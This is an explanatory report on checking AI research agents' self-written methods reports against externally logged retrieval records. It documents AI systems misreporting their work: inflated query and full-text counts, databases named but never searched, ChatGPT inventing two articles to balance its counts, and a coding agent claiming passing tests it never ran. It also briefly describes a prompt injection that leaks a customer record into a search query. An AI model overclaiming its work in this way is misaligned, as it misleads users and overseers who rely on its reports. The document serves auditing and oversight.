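# Model-written methods reports and externally logged retrieval records in AI evidence synthesis

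## Two accounts of the same AI search

Evidence synthesis means finding the studies that bear on a question, judging them, and writing down what they jointly support. Its most familiar form is the systematic review in medicine, where reviewers also publish which databases and search terms they used, how many records they looked at, and why they rejected some studies. AI systems now do a version of this job. A user asks a question, and a language model searches for sources and returns a long text with citations. On request, the model will also write the methods section.

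That methods section is one account of the search. The ordinary software around the model can produce another by logging each query and page request as it happens, and the two accounts can disagree.

### How an AI system searches

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce a research agent (a language model that acts through software tools) to three actions: search, fetch and stop. To search, the model writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. To fetch, the model supplies an address and receives the text of that page. The model keeps searching and fetching until it chooses to stop, then writes its answer.

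The model searches the internet through the software around it. It generates a request as text, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for searching with the company's Claude models, describes the sequence. Claude decides when to search. The API, the interface through which other programs use the model, runs the search and passes the results to Claude, sometimes many times within a single API request. Claude then writes a response that cites its sources. Because the software has to carry out every search, it can also record every search.

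Agents often find a page without opening it. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions that take 20 or more searches each. The search tool returned five snippets per query, each up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) long. The agents averaged 24 to 42 searches per question, depending on the agent and the search method. In some runs, one agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, could also open full documents, and it did so about three times per question. Opening so few documents may be sensible when the snippets are long and the answer is a single fact, but it is not what most people picture when they hear that a reviewer "read the literature".

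An *opened source* is one for which the software returned text to the model beyond the search-result snippet. Requesting a page is not enough, since the request can fail. Yu and colleagues list dead links, sites that block automated visitors, and pages of video or audio that the tool cannot read. They also list relying on snippets without opening the page, which they class as an error of the agent rather than its environment.

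Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a general design in which a lead agent makes a plan and creates subagents, which search separately and send back their findings. A review agent then checks that every claim has an attribution. Unless the software passes along the full record, the lead agent receives only what the subagents return, so if it writes the methods report, part of its account of the search is second-hand.

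### Four records and their authors

A run like this can leave four records, and the useful thing to ask about each is who wrote it.

The *methods report* is the model's own account of how it searched, what it read and why it excluded sources. The model generates it the same way it generates the synthesis, usually at the end, from whatever remains of the run in its input. The number of queries it reports can therefore differ from the number it sent.

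The *retrieval log* is the record of queries, results and page openings that the software around the model writes. Each entry is an *event*, such as a single query or page request, and the component that writes the entries is the *recorder*. The model chooses the words of a query but does not control whether the recorder enters it or how many entries there are. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) make the same distinction for coding agents. They argue that an agent's plan and final report are narration, while the log of its actions is not, because the software running the agent records each action. In the 5,851 programming sessions they studied, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. The distinction is more likely than this figure to apply to literature search.

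Commercial systems already produce data from which such a log could be built. Anthropic's documentation prints a sample response to a question about Claude Shannon's birth. The model first says it will search, and separate blocks then give the query ("claude shannon birth date") and the result (an address, a title and the age of the page). The cited answer follows, then a usage count of one search. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the API executes the tool itself and that both the call and its result appear in the response. The output of OpenAI's deep research models similarly lists each search, each page opening and each search within a page, separately from the final answer.

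A retrieval log can be incomplete even when the model has no part in writing it, because its contents depend on the recorder and its settings. In OpenAI's web search tool, the entry for a search usually includes the queries, but not always. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before they reach its input, so a result in the log may never have reached the model. A developer can also set the API to omit these filtered searches from the response.

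Two further records sit between the methods report and the log, and readers easily mistake either for the log. The *reasoning trace* is the text that a model produces while it works. Chen and colleagues describe each turn of a search as a reasoning trace, then an action, then a result. A trace can show the purpose of a query that is misleading on its own. In their example, an agent sends the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which looks like a search for a video game studio. The preceding trace shows what a list of queries would not, that the agent is looking for a composer with a Grammy and that progressive house is its tentative guess for the musical subgenre.

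The model writes its own reasoning trace, so the trace is not part of the external record. A statement in the trace that the model has read a paper is the same kind of evidence as that statement in the methods report. Outsiders also seldom see the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's API never returns the raw reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model, and many recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary to developers who ask for one.

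The *activity display* is the summary of steps that a product shows its user. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a finished report with a section on the sources used and a history of the research. These displays mix lists of events with model-written prose, though they can look like logs. Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* describes a panel that lists web searches alongside ChatGPT's actions and the reasons for them. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a helpful model-written note in the activity log, which said that some sources used different age bands and explained how the model would map them onto the ones the user had requested. The company that makes the product decides what the display includes. OpenAI gives its business customers' administrators details of deep research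 activity through a separate compliance interface.

### Why anyone wants a methods report

Even when software can log the search, there is reason to ask the model for its own account, because a synthesis can mislead by what it omits, and checking the citations does not reveal omissions. A reader who looks up every quotation in a synthesis and finds them all accurate knows that the cited papers contain what the synthesis attributes to them, but learns nothing about papers that the search never reached or that the model found and then ignored.

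Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how this happens without any false citations. An early document that supports a claim leads the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. To measure the effect, they connected a public agent, Open Deep Research, to fixed collections of documents on 36 questions. They ran each question with the supporting documents ranked first and again with the opposing documents ranked first. Every document had a score between −1 and 1 for the direction of its evidence, so they could compare the average score of the documents the agent read with that of the whole collection.

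After two documents, the average of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, although the collection was identical. In 49% of runs, that average fell on a different side (positive, neutral or negative) from the collection as a whole. By the fourth round, 64% of the paired runs had produced different queries and 75% had opened a different sequence of documents. Two documents is a very short search, but the ranking still moved the average by about 0.24 in a separate test with four rounds of searching, two other models and 200 questions from medical reviews. These differences could occur even if the agent quoted every document it read accurately.

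An agent can also leave out evidence that its search found. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge the work of research agents, includes a deliberately altered case about environmental enrichment (more stimulating housing) and inflammation in young and aged male mice. In the original passage, the agent notes two findings from its search: a review in which prolonged enrichment decreased inflammatory signalling molecules, and a study that found a reduction when enrichment began in middle age. The altered passage omits both and goes straight to the remark that the first search had mostly returned the baseline effects of ageing. It still reads well and mentions a gap in the evidence, which tends to reassure a reader. Only someone who knew what the search had returned could tell that the strongest findings were missing.

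*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) sets out four things that an auditor of such a text would have to establish:

- which evidence supports each claim;
- whether that evidence really entails the claim;
- whether the agent considered contradictory evidence and dealt with it properly;
- whether it assessed other interpretations.

A patient reader with the cited papers can manage the first two. The others concern what happened during the research, which is hard to determine from the finished synthesis. The same paper argues that current research agents leave no trace that would let a reader follow explicit reasoning steps from evidence to claim. Commercial systems provide part of this trace by listing searches and attaching citations to sentences, but they mostly omit the reasoning that leads from a page to a conclusion.

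A methods report may fill this gap. It can name the databases and search terms, and it can contain *exclusion claims*, which are statements that the model considered a source and rejected it, usually with a reason. A retrieval log can show that the software returned a page to the model, and comparing the log with the reference list can show that the synthesis does not cite that page. Neither can show whether the model left the page out because the sample was too small or because it lost track of the page forty steps earlier.

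### An invented example

The following case is invented. A user asks an AI system to review the research on a medical question. The system returns a synthesis that cites 12 sources, with this methods report at the end:

> We searched PubMed, Embase and Scopus with 14 queries and screened 212 records. We read 38 full texts, excluded 26 and included 12.

PubMed, Embase and Scopus are databases of research literature. Screening a record means judging, usually from its title and abstract, whether the study deserves a full reading.

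The operator of the system also kept a retrieval log. Its events, with the synthesis's reference list set against them, come to the following:

| Retrieval log | Count |
|---|---|
| Queries | 9 (6 to a web search engine, 3 to PubMed) |
| Distinct records in the results | 131 |
| Page requests | 17 |
| Page requests that failed | 3 |
| Opened sources | 14 |
| Cited sources that the model had opened | 9 of 12 |

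Someone who received only the synthesis and its methods report would have no reason to suspect that the second set of numbers existed. Someone who has both records needs to know how methods reports and logs come to differ, and whether a gap like this one is ordinary. They also need to know which record to rely on for what, since the log has the counts but only the model's account has the reasons. And because the operator's own software wrote the log, they need to know what would allow an outsider with no particular reason to trust the model or the operator to check it.

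## What to record while the system searches

The retrieval log in the invented example supported six counts. If the recorder had saved only the queries, the log would have supported only one, and nobody could have checked the claim of 38 full texts. Much of what a recorder misses cannot be recovered later, because search rankings and web pages change.

### The fields

A log that can be set against a methods report needs roughly these fields:

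| Field | What it lets a checker establish |
|---|---|
| Run and exact model version | Which search the log describes, and which system ran it |
| The question as the searching model received it | Whether the system searched for what the user asked |
| Tool, database and settings | Whether a named database really took part |
| Exact query and filters | What the search could have found |
| Time | The order of events, and which version of a page the model could have received |
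| Ranked results | What the search offered, including what the model passed over |
| Page address | Which source the model tried to open |
| Success or error | Whether the attempt worked |
| Text returned, and where it was cut off | How much of the source arrived |
| Identity of the agent | Which agent did the reading |

The question is on the list because the searching model may not receive it as the user typed it. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's deep research, an intermediate model asks clarifying questions and rewrites the request in more detail before the research model starts. The research model's methods report could then accurately describe a search for a slightly different question from the one the user typed.

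Search results depend on the tool's settings as well as the query. The Google search tool in the study by Yu and colleagues takes a country, a language, a time range and a number of results, and by default returns ten results for the United States. OpenAI's tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains. Without a record of these settings, a checker cannot tell whether a study is missing from the results because the search engine ranked it low or because a filter removed it.

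An ordered log also supports analyses that its designers may not have planned. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three research agents questions with key details removed. They traced each word of every query to where it first appeared, whether in the user's question, an earlier query or a retrieved document. They attributed words found in none of these to the model's training. They also measured how many of the documents at each step were new. With vaguer questions, the agents searched more broadly, and their queries drew less on the user's wording and more on their training. A methods report is unlikely to mention this, although a user would want to know it.

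Even counting queries takes care. One of the agents in that study can send several queries in a single call to the search tool, so "14 queries" might mean 14 calls or far fewer. Bills can't replace a log, because providers charge for different things. Google charges for each query, while Anthropic charges for each search unless it fails. Failed searches still count towards the limit a developer sets.

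When Anthropic's search tool fails, the API still returns the standard HTTP success code and puts the error inside the response. A search that works but matches nothing returns the same code with an empty list. A log that saved only the code could not distinguish the two, and only the empty list is evidence, though weak, of a gap in the literature.

Here is one entry from the invented run, for a page request:

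```
run:       0412
event:     23 of 26
time:      2026-11-12 14:07:32 UTC
model:     example-model-2026-10-01
agent:     subagent 2, started by the lead agent
tool:      page fetch, cached copies allowed
request:   full address of the article (result 4 of event 19)
outcome:   success
text:      first 10,000 tokens, saved as 0412-23
cut off:   yes, at the token limit, partway through "Methods"
```

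A checker can tell from this that subagent 2 opened the article and that the text broke off before the results section. If the methods report lists the article among the full texts the system read, that is an overclaim unless another event supplied the rest of the text.

The log should also record the start and end of each run, so that readers can tell a run with no searches from one whose log went missing. Chatbots sometimes answer without searching when they should have searched. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes one such case. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told *Wired* that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, journalism researchers at Columbia University asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The article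 attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search, and notes that AI companies do not disclose exactly how their systems decide.

### Listed, opened, in context, used

Words like "reviewed" and "consulted" can cover at least four degrees of contact with a source:

1. Listed: the source appeared in search results.
2. Opened: the software returned text from the source itself.
3. In context: that text was in the model's input when it wrote the answer.
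4. Used: the text affected what the answer says.

The model that writes the report may not see much of the text that the system retrieved. A subagent may open a paper and send the lead agent only two sentences about it. In a long run, the software may remove older pages from the context to make room. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can also use code to filter fetched pages, as it can with search results. If the code discards everything, none of the page's text enters the context, even though the request succeeded.

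A log can show that a source was listed, opened or in the model's context if the recorder saves the result lists, the returned text and the input to the model's final call. Even a complete log cannot show whether the model used the source, because the recorder sits between the model and its tools, and the model makes no request when it draws on text already in its input.

The fact that a system retrieved a page is weak evidence that it used the page. Yu and colleagues had a model judge why each run failed. For 12 of 100 runs on the benchmark BrowseComp and 18 of 100 on the Chinese benchmark XBench-DS, both with the agent model MiroThinker-30B, the judging model found that the agent had retrieved relevant information but failed to use it in its reasoning. A model may also write a sentence from its training and then attach a page that happens to support it.

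Citations are the closest available evidence that a model used a page. Google's API links each citation to an exact stretch of the answer, so a reader can see which page the system credits, but not where the model got the sentence. Wen and colleagues offer a clue to which documents influenced the search. If an unusual term first appears in a retrieved document and then in the next query, the document probably shaped that query, although the model may have known the term already. A researcher could test influence directly by deleting a page and rerunning the model. This would require an experiment beyond reading the log, with many runs, because an agent can give different answers to the same question even when no page is deleted.

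### The page request that went to a search engine

Log entries also need interpretation. In one trace that Yu and colleagues print, the agent's reasoning reads "Open the page." The agent then called the Google search tool, using as its query the full address of a page on the US Navy's history website about allied ships. The call was well formed and the address was fine, but the agent had picked the wrong tool, because a search returns only snippets and not the page's full text.

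A program tallying the log would correctly count one more query and no page opening. But someone who read only the log might conclude that the agent never tried to open the page. From the reasoning trace alone, a reader might conclude that the agent did open it, and a model that wrote its methods report from the trace could easily list the page as read.

In a second trace, the agent wrote "Now open the page" in its reasoning but again called the search tool, with the query "Bull Wall Wikipedia page content" and a setting from a different tool. The API rejected the call. The log would show a failed search, although the agent had meant to open a page.

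Mix-ups like the Navy case were common. Across four benchmarks, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify MiroThinker-30B's steps, and it labeled 2,597 of 19,574, about 13%, as using a tool for a job it does not do. One common pattern they describe is typing an address into a search engine. MiroThinker-30B is small by current standards, so leading systems probably make this kind of mistake less often.

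The log should keep the tool's name and the raw request exactly as the model wrote them, with any interpretation in a separate field. A simple rule can flag queries that are actually web addresses. Rewriting such an entry as "page opened" would introduce the error the log is meant to catch.

### Where logs have gaps

When a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the searches on its own computers, the operator's log contains only what the provider sends back. That depends partly on settings. According to OpenAI's *Input Items*, a developer has to request search results and source lists by name. Anthropic's API may also pause partway through a long series of searches, and the developer then continues with a new request. A recorder that starts a new log for each request will split the series across several logs.

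Anthropic's fetch tool may return a cached page that is older than the live one, and newer versions of the tool have a setting that controls this. OpenAI's search tool can work entirely from cached pages if the developer turns off live access, but the older preview version ignores that setting and behaves as if live access were on. Someone who checks a quotation against today's page may therefore see different text from what the model received. Only the saved text, or at least a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), can show whether the two match.

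A snippet is also easy to mistake for a full text. Yu and colleagues classified 20 of GPT-5-mini's 100 BrowseComp runs as relying on snippets instead of opening the pages. Companies' data labels can add to the confusion. OpenAI's documentation describes its source list both as every address retrieved during a search and as the addresses the model "consulted", but such a list can include pages that were never opened.

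A page can also open successfully but contain almost nothing. rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a tutorial page that returned only a title, a notice and an empty menu, because the rest depended on JavaScript, which the tool does not run. In another test, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the returned text ended in the navigation links before the tutorial began. Logging the length of the returned text and the point where it was cut off would expose both problems. These are one person's tests, and they rely partly on Claude's description of what it received, which is the kind of evidence a log should replace.

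Subagents may keep their own logs. If the operator saves only the lead agent's log, the most detailed part of the search is missing, and a correctly reported count of page openings will look too high. Each entry therefore needs to identify the agent it records and the agent that started that agent. Similarly, when Claude runs a search from within code, Anthropic labels the search with a pointer to the piece of code that made it.

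Finally, text can drop out of the model's input during a long run. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models with larger context windows. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens, so a single paper could nearly fill that space, though the two companies may count tokens differently. In Yu and colleagues' tests, MiroThinker-30B averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task, so a page it opened early could have dropped out of its input before it wrote the answer. The recorder should log an event whenever earlier text is removed or summarized.

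### Existing formats

Developers can build on PROV, a general format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, instead of inventing their own. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. A page request would be an activity that used an address and produced a text, with the model as the responsible program. PROV was not designed for search, so developers have to add their own fields for the query, the ranking and the cut-off point. It also has a relation for saying that one thing derives from another. If a recorder automatically applied this relation between a synthesis and its sources, the record would include claims that the model used those sources, which the recorder cannot observe.

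*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds prompts, responses and decisions, and links them to the rest of a workflow, which helps when one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. It collects some of this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built it for scientific computing and tested it across local devices, cloud services and supercomputers, so applying it to literature search is an extrapolation. It would be most useful there for linking what a subagent read to what the lead agent wrote.

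OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, comes closest to a ready-made retrieval log. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the query text and the retrieved documents, each with an identifier and a score. Axiom, which sells logging software, also lists fields that identify the agent and the conversation. The most useful field for establishing what was in context is the chat history that the model received as input, which can include tool call results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes that field opt-in. OpenObserve, another logging company, explains that prompts and responses routinely contain personal information.

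The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the entry for a model call as "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.40 was the first to include a dedicated entry for retrieval. For a new system, OpenTelemetry with message content switched on probably captures the most for the least work, though the operator should save the conventions' version number with the log.

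### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expose

The three companies give developers quite different amounts of material. This is what their documentation describes:

| Service | Queries | Results | Page openings | Page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Usually | Addresses, on request | Yes, with reasoning models | No field described |
| Anthropic search and fetch | Yes | Addresses, titles and page dates | Yes | Encrypted for search results, readable for fetched pages |
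| Google Search through the Gemini API | Yes | Cited pages only | No field described | No field described |
| Gemini Deep Research agent | Not in the progress stream | Not in the progress stream | Not in the progress stream | Not in the progress stream |

Anthropic's services expose the most. A fetched page comes back in full, up to any limit the developer has set, with the time of retrieval. For searches, the developer can see which pages were listed, but the text the model received from them is encrypted, except for quotations of up to 150 characters attached to citations. The developer therefore can't establish from search results alone exactly what text the model had in context.

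As a security measure, Anthropic allows Claude to fetch only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either in a user's message or in earlier tool output. This helps checkers because every page request should trace back to an earlier message or log entry. If one does not, the log is probably incomplete.

Google's ordinary search tool gives the developer the queries, but the results entry contains only code for displaying search suggestions. The output omits pages that the search found but the answer did not cite, so nobody can use it to check an exclusion claim. Another Google response format gives each cited source as an address on a Google domain, with only the website's name beside it. A log that keeps only this information depends on Google's redirects continuing to work.

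Google's Deep Research agent, the product most like an evidence reviewer, shows the least of its search as it runs. *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates about 80 queries for a typical task and up to 160 for the larger version, but the progress stream contains only summaries of the agent's thoughts, the text of the report and any images. The summaries are off by default, and without them the stream may contain only the final result. Because the model writes the thoughts, a developer who saves the whole stream has a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, but no retrieval log.

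People who use finished products usually see less than developers do. OpenAI requires developers to show clickable citations wherever they display web results, and Anthropic requires them to cite the original source when they show its output directly to users. Those rules cover the pages that an answer cites. OpenAI suggests that developers may also want to show users the record of tool calls, but doesn't require it.

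Operators who need a better log can supply the search tool themselves. Both OpenAI's deep research models and Google's agent can connect to outside servers through MCP, and OpenAI requires such a server to offer one tool for searching and another for fetching documents. An operator who runs the server can record every query it receives and every document it returns. This works best for a fixed collection, such as a library's database. Google also turns on its own search by default, and the operator's log would not include anything the agent finds that way.

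### How much to keep

Storage is the weakest reason to record less. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 10 kilobytes and a research paper about 500. If all 14 sources opened in the invented run were 500-kilobyte papers, saving them would take 7 megabytes, and a thousand such runs would take 7 gigabytes. Saving the model's full input at every step would take much more, because each input repeats most of the previous one. The recorder can avoid this repetition by saving each text once and listing which texts, or parts of texts, were in the input at each step.

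Privacy is a more serious objection. Queries can reveal a patient's condition or a company's plans, and can leak data outright. In OpenAI's example, hidden instructions on a web page lead a model to copy a customer's record into its next search query. The log would let the operator discover this, but it would also hold another copy of the record. OpenAI still recommends logging deep research requests, and the case for it is strong because the system has already sent the query by the time anyone could decide not to save it. Anthropic warns that website publishers may also keep any information in an address that Claude fetches.

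A log is still needed when the provider stores requests. OpenAI's API keeps requests for 30 days if the developer has storage switched on, unless the organisation has arranged for zero data retention. People may rely on a synthesis for years, long after those requests are deleted. An organisation that chooses zero retention for privacy will have no log unless it keeps its own.

Copyright mainly affects the saved text. Keeping a private copy of a paywalled article and sharing it with an outside checker are separate acts, and whether either is lawful depends on the country and the publisher's licence. A sensible compromise is to keep the queries, results, addresses, times, errors and cut-off points for as long as the synthesis is in use, with personal details removed from any public version. The full texts can be kept in a restricted store for a shorter period. An outsider could then check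 most claims about the search from the public version, but would need access to the restricted store, or an unchanged copy of the page, to check what the model received.

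## Checking a methods report against the log, claim by claim

In the invented example, the methods report gives the right number of included sources but a badly wrong number of full texts, so a single verdict on the whole report would mislead readers. Checking works better when the checker splits the report into separate claims, decides what log evidence would support each one, and only then opens the log. A checker who reads the log first will be tempted to interpret a vague word like "screened" in whichever way matches the logged numbers.

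### Splitting and sorting the claims

The report's two sentences contain eight claims: the system searched PubMed, searched Embase, searched Scopus, sent 14 queries, screened 212 records, read 38 full texts, excluded 26 and included 12. They also imply that the system read the 12 sources it included, since those are the ones left from the 38 after the exclusions. Readers will rely on this implied claim as much as on the stated ones, so it belongs on the list of claims to check.

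When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from coding agents' final reports, 62.7% were about actions, 32.0% about outcomes and 5.3% about non-actions, meaning things the agent had not done. For a search report it is worth adding counts, coverage and reasons, because each needs different evidence:

| Type | Example | Log evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "We searched PubMed" | At least one successful event of that kind |
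| Count | "14 queries" | The same number of events, under a counting rule fixed in advance |
| Coverage | "We read every source we cite" | A matching event for every source |
| Non-action | "We did not open any preprints" | No such event in a complete log |
| Outcome | "We searched until no new studies appeared" | Final queries that returned only records already seen |
| Reason | "We excluded the study because its sample was small" | None for the reason itself, only for facts it depends on, such as whether the model received the sample size |

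Outcome claims are easy to accept without proper checking, because the log often contains plenty of activity on the right subject. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, the agent reported "All tests pass" after a session where it had searched the text of test files but never run a test. A search agent would make the same mistake if it reported that no new studies were appearing when its last query had returned a dozen new ones.

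### Supported, contradicted, undecidable or beyond the record

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that a checker should settle four things before giving any verdict: the policy or standard, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule. They then allow three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. They also list separately what stays out of reach even when every record is present, such as what a person understood when approving an action. Adapted to a retrieval log, this gives four labels:

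- Supported: the log contains the evidence that the claim needs.
- Contradicted: the log shows that the claim is false.
- Undecidable: a retrieval log could settle the claim, but this one can't, because an entry or field is missing or the claim is too vague to test.
- Beyond the record: no retrieval log could settle the claim, however complete.

A checker who confuses "contradicted" with "undecidable" may accuse a system of an overclaim when only the record-keeping is at fault. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to use a separate authorization server to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the firm's claim to have followed its policy is false. For another, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage,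 so an approval may have existed and the claim is undecidable.

In their proof, two different histories leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A checker who sees only the records has to give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" for the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". For example, if a subagent's log is missing from a literature search, that subagent might have opened 24 more papers or none, and the surviving log would look the same.

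Whether an incomplete log is enough to check a claim depends on the type of claim. A single logged PubMed query supports "We searched PubMed" even if half the log is missing, but only a complete log can contradict it. One cited source that the system never opened contradicts "We read every source we cite", but showing that it was never opened requires a complete record of page requests. Supporting that claim requires a matching log entry for every cited source. If the report states a number of queries, a log with more queries contradicts it even if entries are missing, while a log with fewer contradicts it only if the log is complete.

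*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), an audit of agents that search for scientific papers, follows this rule. It separates runs in which the target paper appeared in the agent's results from runs in which the agent tried to inspect it. One of the 540 runs in one test condition ended in an API error, and the audit treated that run as unobservable instead of assuming that the agent had ignored the paper. In a separate retry, the agent found and inspected the paper but still answered incorrectly. The retry doesn't prove what happened in the failed run, but it shows why a missing record is weak evidence that an agent ignored a paper.

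### Matching claims to events

Simple rules should do as much of the matching as possible. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's system, a program took any file or command named in a claim and looked for the first log entry that contained it. The program reversed this rule for claims that an agent had not done something, so "I did not modify the config" counted as supported if no entry touched that file. Rules settled 45.2% of the verdicts. A language model judged most of the others and was much too lenient towards the agents.

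In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) uses a different check for each kind of claim. The software that runs the agent keeps a receipt for each tool call, including the number of results. If the agent reports a count, a checking program compares it with the receipt. If the agent reports finding nothing, the program checks that the result count was zero. If the agent cites a web page, the program checks that a fetch took place. For an inference, such as "Alice seems stressed", the program can only confirm that the underlying emails exist.

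Basu tested this on 1,800 sample responses, 1,200 of which contained inserted errors. The program detected 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. Errors in real methods reports are probably harder to catch, because Basu's were clean substitutions, such as "5 emails" where the tool had returned 3. Real reports also use words like "screened" and "considered", which don't correspond to any single field in the log.

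In a literature search, the same article may have a publisher's page, a PubMed entry and a preprint, each at a different address. A program that compares only addresses will label a source "never opened" when the model read another copy, so it should match on the article's DOI (a permanent identifier) where there is one. The program could also wrongly accept a claim to have read the full text when the model opened only the PubMed page, which usually contains the abstract but not the article. Opening that page should count only as opening the source.

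Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measure breadth and depth of reading separately in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave coding agents sets of files to review and used a program to identify the lines that occurred in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines reached the main agent or a subagent. The program also calculated what share of all the unique lines reached them. The threshold for touching a file is deliberately low, so a claim to have read an untouched file is false. The same method would work for papers if the recorder saved the text that the software returned.

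Smyth and colleagues calculated coverage first, then gave a language model the finished review and the coverage figures, but not the transcript. The model judged whether an incomplete review claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or left it unmentioned. A checker who only looks up the report's claims in the log will miss an unmentioned gap, because there is no claim to look up. The checker therefore also has to look for each logged event in the report.

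### The invented report, worked through

Suppose the log in the invented example covers the lead agent and every subagent, each agent's record has a start and an end, and the event numbers have no gaps. The log can then contradict claims as well as support them.

| Claim | Log and reference list | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Searched PubMed | 3 queries | Supported |
| Searched Embase | No queries | Contradicted |
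| Searched Scopus | No queries | Contradicted |
| Sent 14 queries | 9 queries | Contradicted |
| Screened 212 records | 212 results, 131 of them distinct | Supported as a count of results; the screening is beyond the record |
| Read 38 full texts | 14 opened sources | Contradicted |
| Excluded 26 of the full texts | 5 opened sources not cited | Contradicted |
| Included 12 sources | 12 in the reference list | Supported |
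| Read all 12 (implied) | 9 opened | Contradicted |

The methods report claims 14 queries, but the log shows nine calls. Both numbers could be right if some calls carried several queries, so the checker opens the nine raw requests and finds one query in each. The claim is therefore false. The model may have confused the number of queries with the number of opened sources, which is 14.

The six queries that didn't go to PubMed, two-thirds of the total, went to a web search engine that the report doesn't mention. The system didn't search Embase or Scopus, although the report names both. The web search engine may have returned articles that those databases also list, which might explain why the model named them, but a reader who sees three databases named will assume that the system searched each one. A breakdown by source would have made the missing search engine and the unsearched databases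 easier to spot. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) explains that PRISMA-S, the literature search extension to a widely used guideline for reporting systematic reviews, recommends giving the number of records found in each source.

The figure of 212 screened records matches the total number of results in the saved lists. The six web searches returned 10 results each, and the three PubMed searches returned 152 in total. Removing repeats leaves 131. The model apparently counted every snippet it received as a screened record.

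This is loose wording more than invention. *Do we feel colours?*, a systematic review of research on colour and emotion, explains in its methods that PRISMA defines a record as a title or abstract listed in a database or website, and a report as the full text. A search snippet is at least close to a record. A human reviewer would normally remove duplicates first, and would have reported 212 records found, 81 duplicates removed and 131 screened. The log doesn't show whether the model judged each record or only had it in its input.

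The claim of 38 full texts is false on any such reading, because the system made only 17 page requests. Fourteen of them succeeded, but the text returned for event 23 broke off partway through the article's methods section, so the system retrieved at most 13 full texts. *PRISMA2020* describes a standard flow diagram with separate places for the number of full texts that reviewers sought and the number they could not retrieve. Here those numbers would be 17 and 3.

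With a different search tool, it might be impossible to resolve the same gap from the log. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had an agent built on an Anthropic model compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent wrote 18 reports containing 961 citations and never used its tool for fetching pages. Because Anthropic encrypts the search result text, a log of those runs would show that the agent requested no pages, but not whether it had received a short snippet or most of an article.

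The log contradicts the report's claim that the system excluded 26 of 38 full texts and included 12. The log shows 14 opened sources, of which the synthesis cites 9, so the system can have excluded at most 5 after opening them. It may have rejected many more from their snippets, and "excluded 26" could be true of that earlier stage, but the report places the exclusions after the reading of full texts. The report's numbers do add up, which can give a false impression of careful bookkeeping.

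A report's numbers may even add up because the model made them do so. In May 2025, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to search PubMed for studies of AI in dental implantology (*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, 2025). ChatGPT reported 13 eligible articles but listed only 11. It accounted for the difference with two articles that did not exist, and gave reasons for them. Bencze and colleagues could detect this by looking for the articles. ChatGPT also reported that its search had retrieved 114 records, but checking that number would require a retrieval log.

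The system cited three sources that it never opened. Suppose all three appeared in the search results, and the system tried to open one but the request failed. The model then probably cited them from their snippets, as Sharma and Suchdev's Anthropic agent did for entire reports. The citations may well be accurate, since a snippet can contain the finding that the synthesis mentions, but they falsely imply that the system read the sources.

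A methods report that matched the log would be less impressive but more useful:

> We sent 3 queries to PubMed and 6 to a web search engine. Together they returned 212 results, or 131 after we removed duplicates. We requested 17 pages and received text from 14, at least one of them incomplete. The synthesis cites 12 sources. We opened 9 of them and saw the other 3 only in search results.

### How well software can check prose

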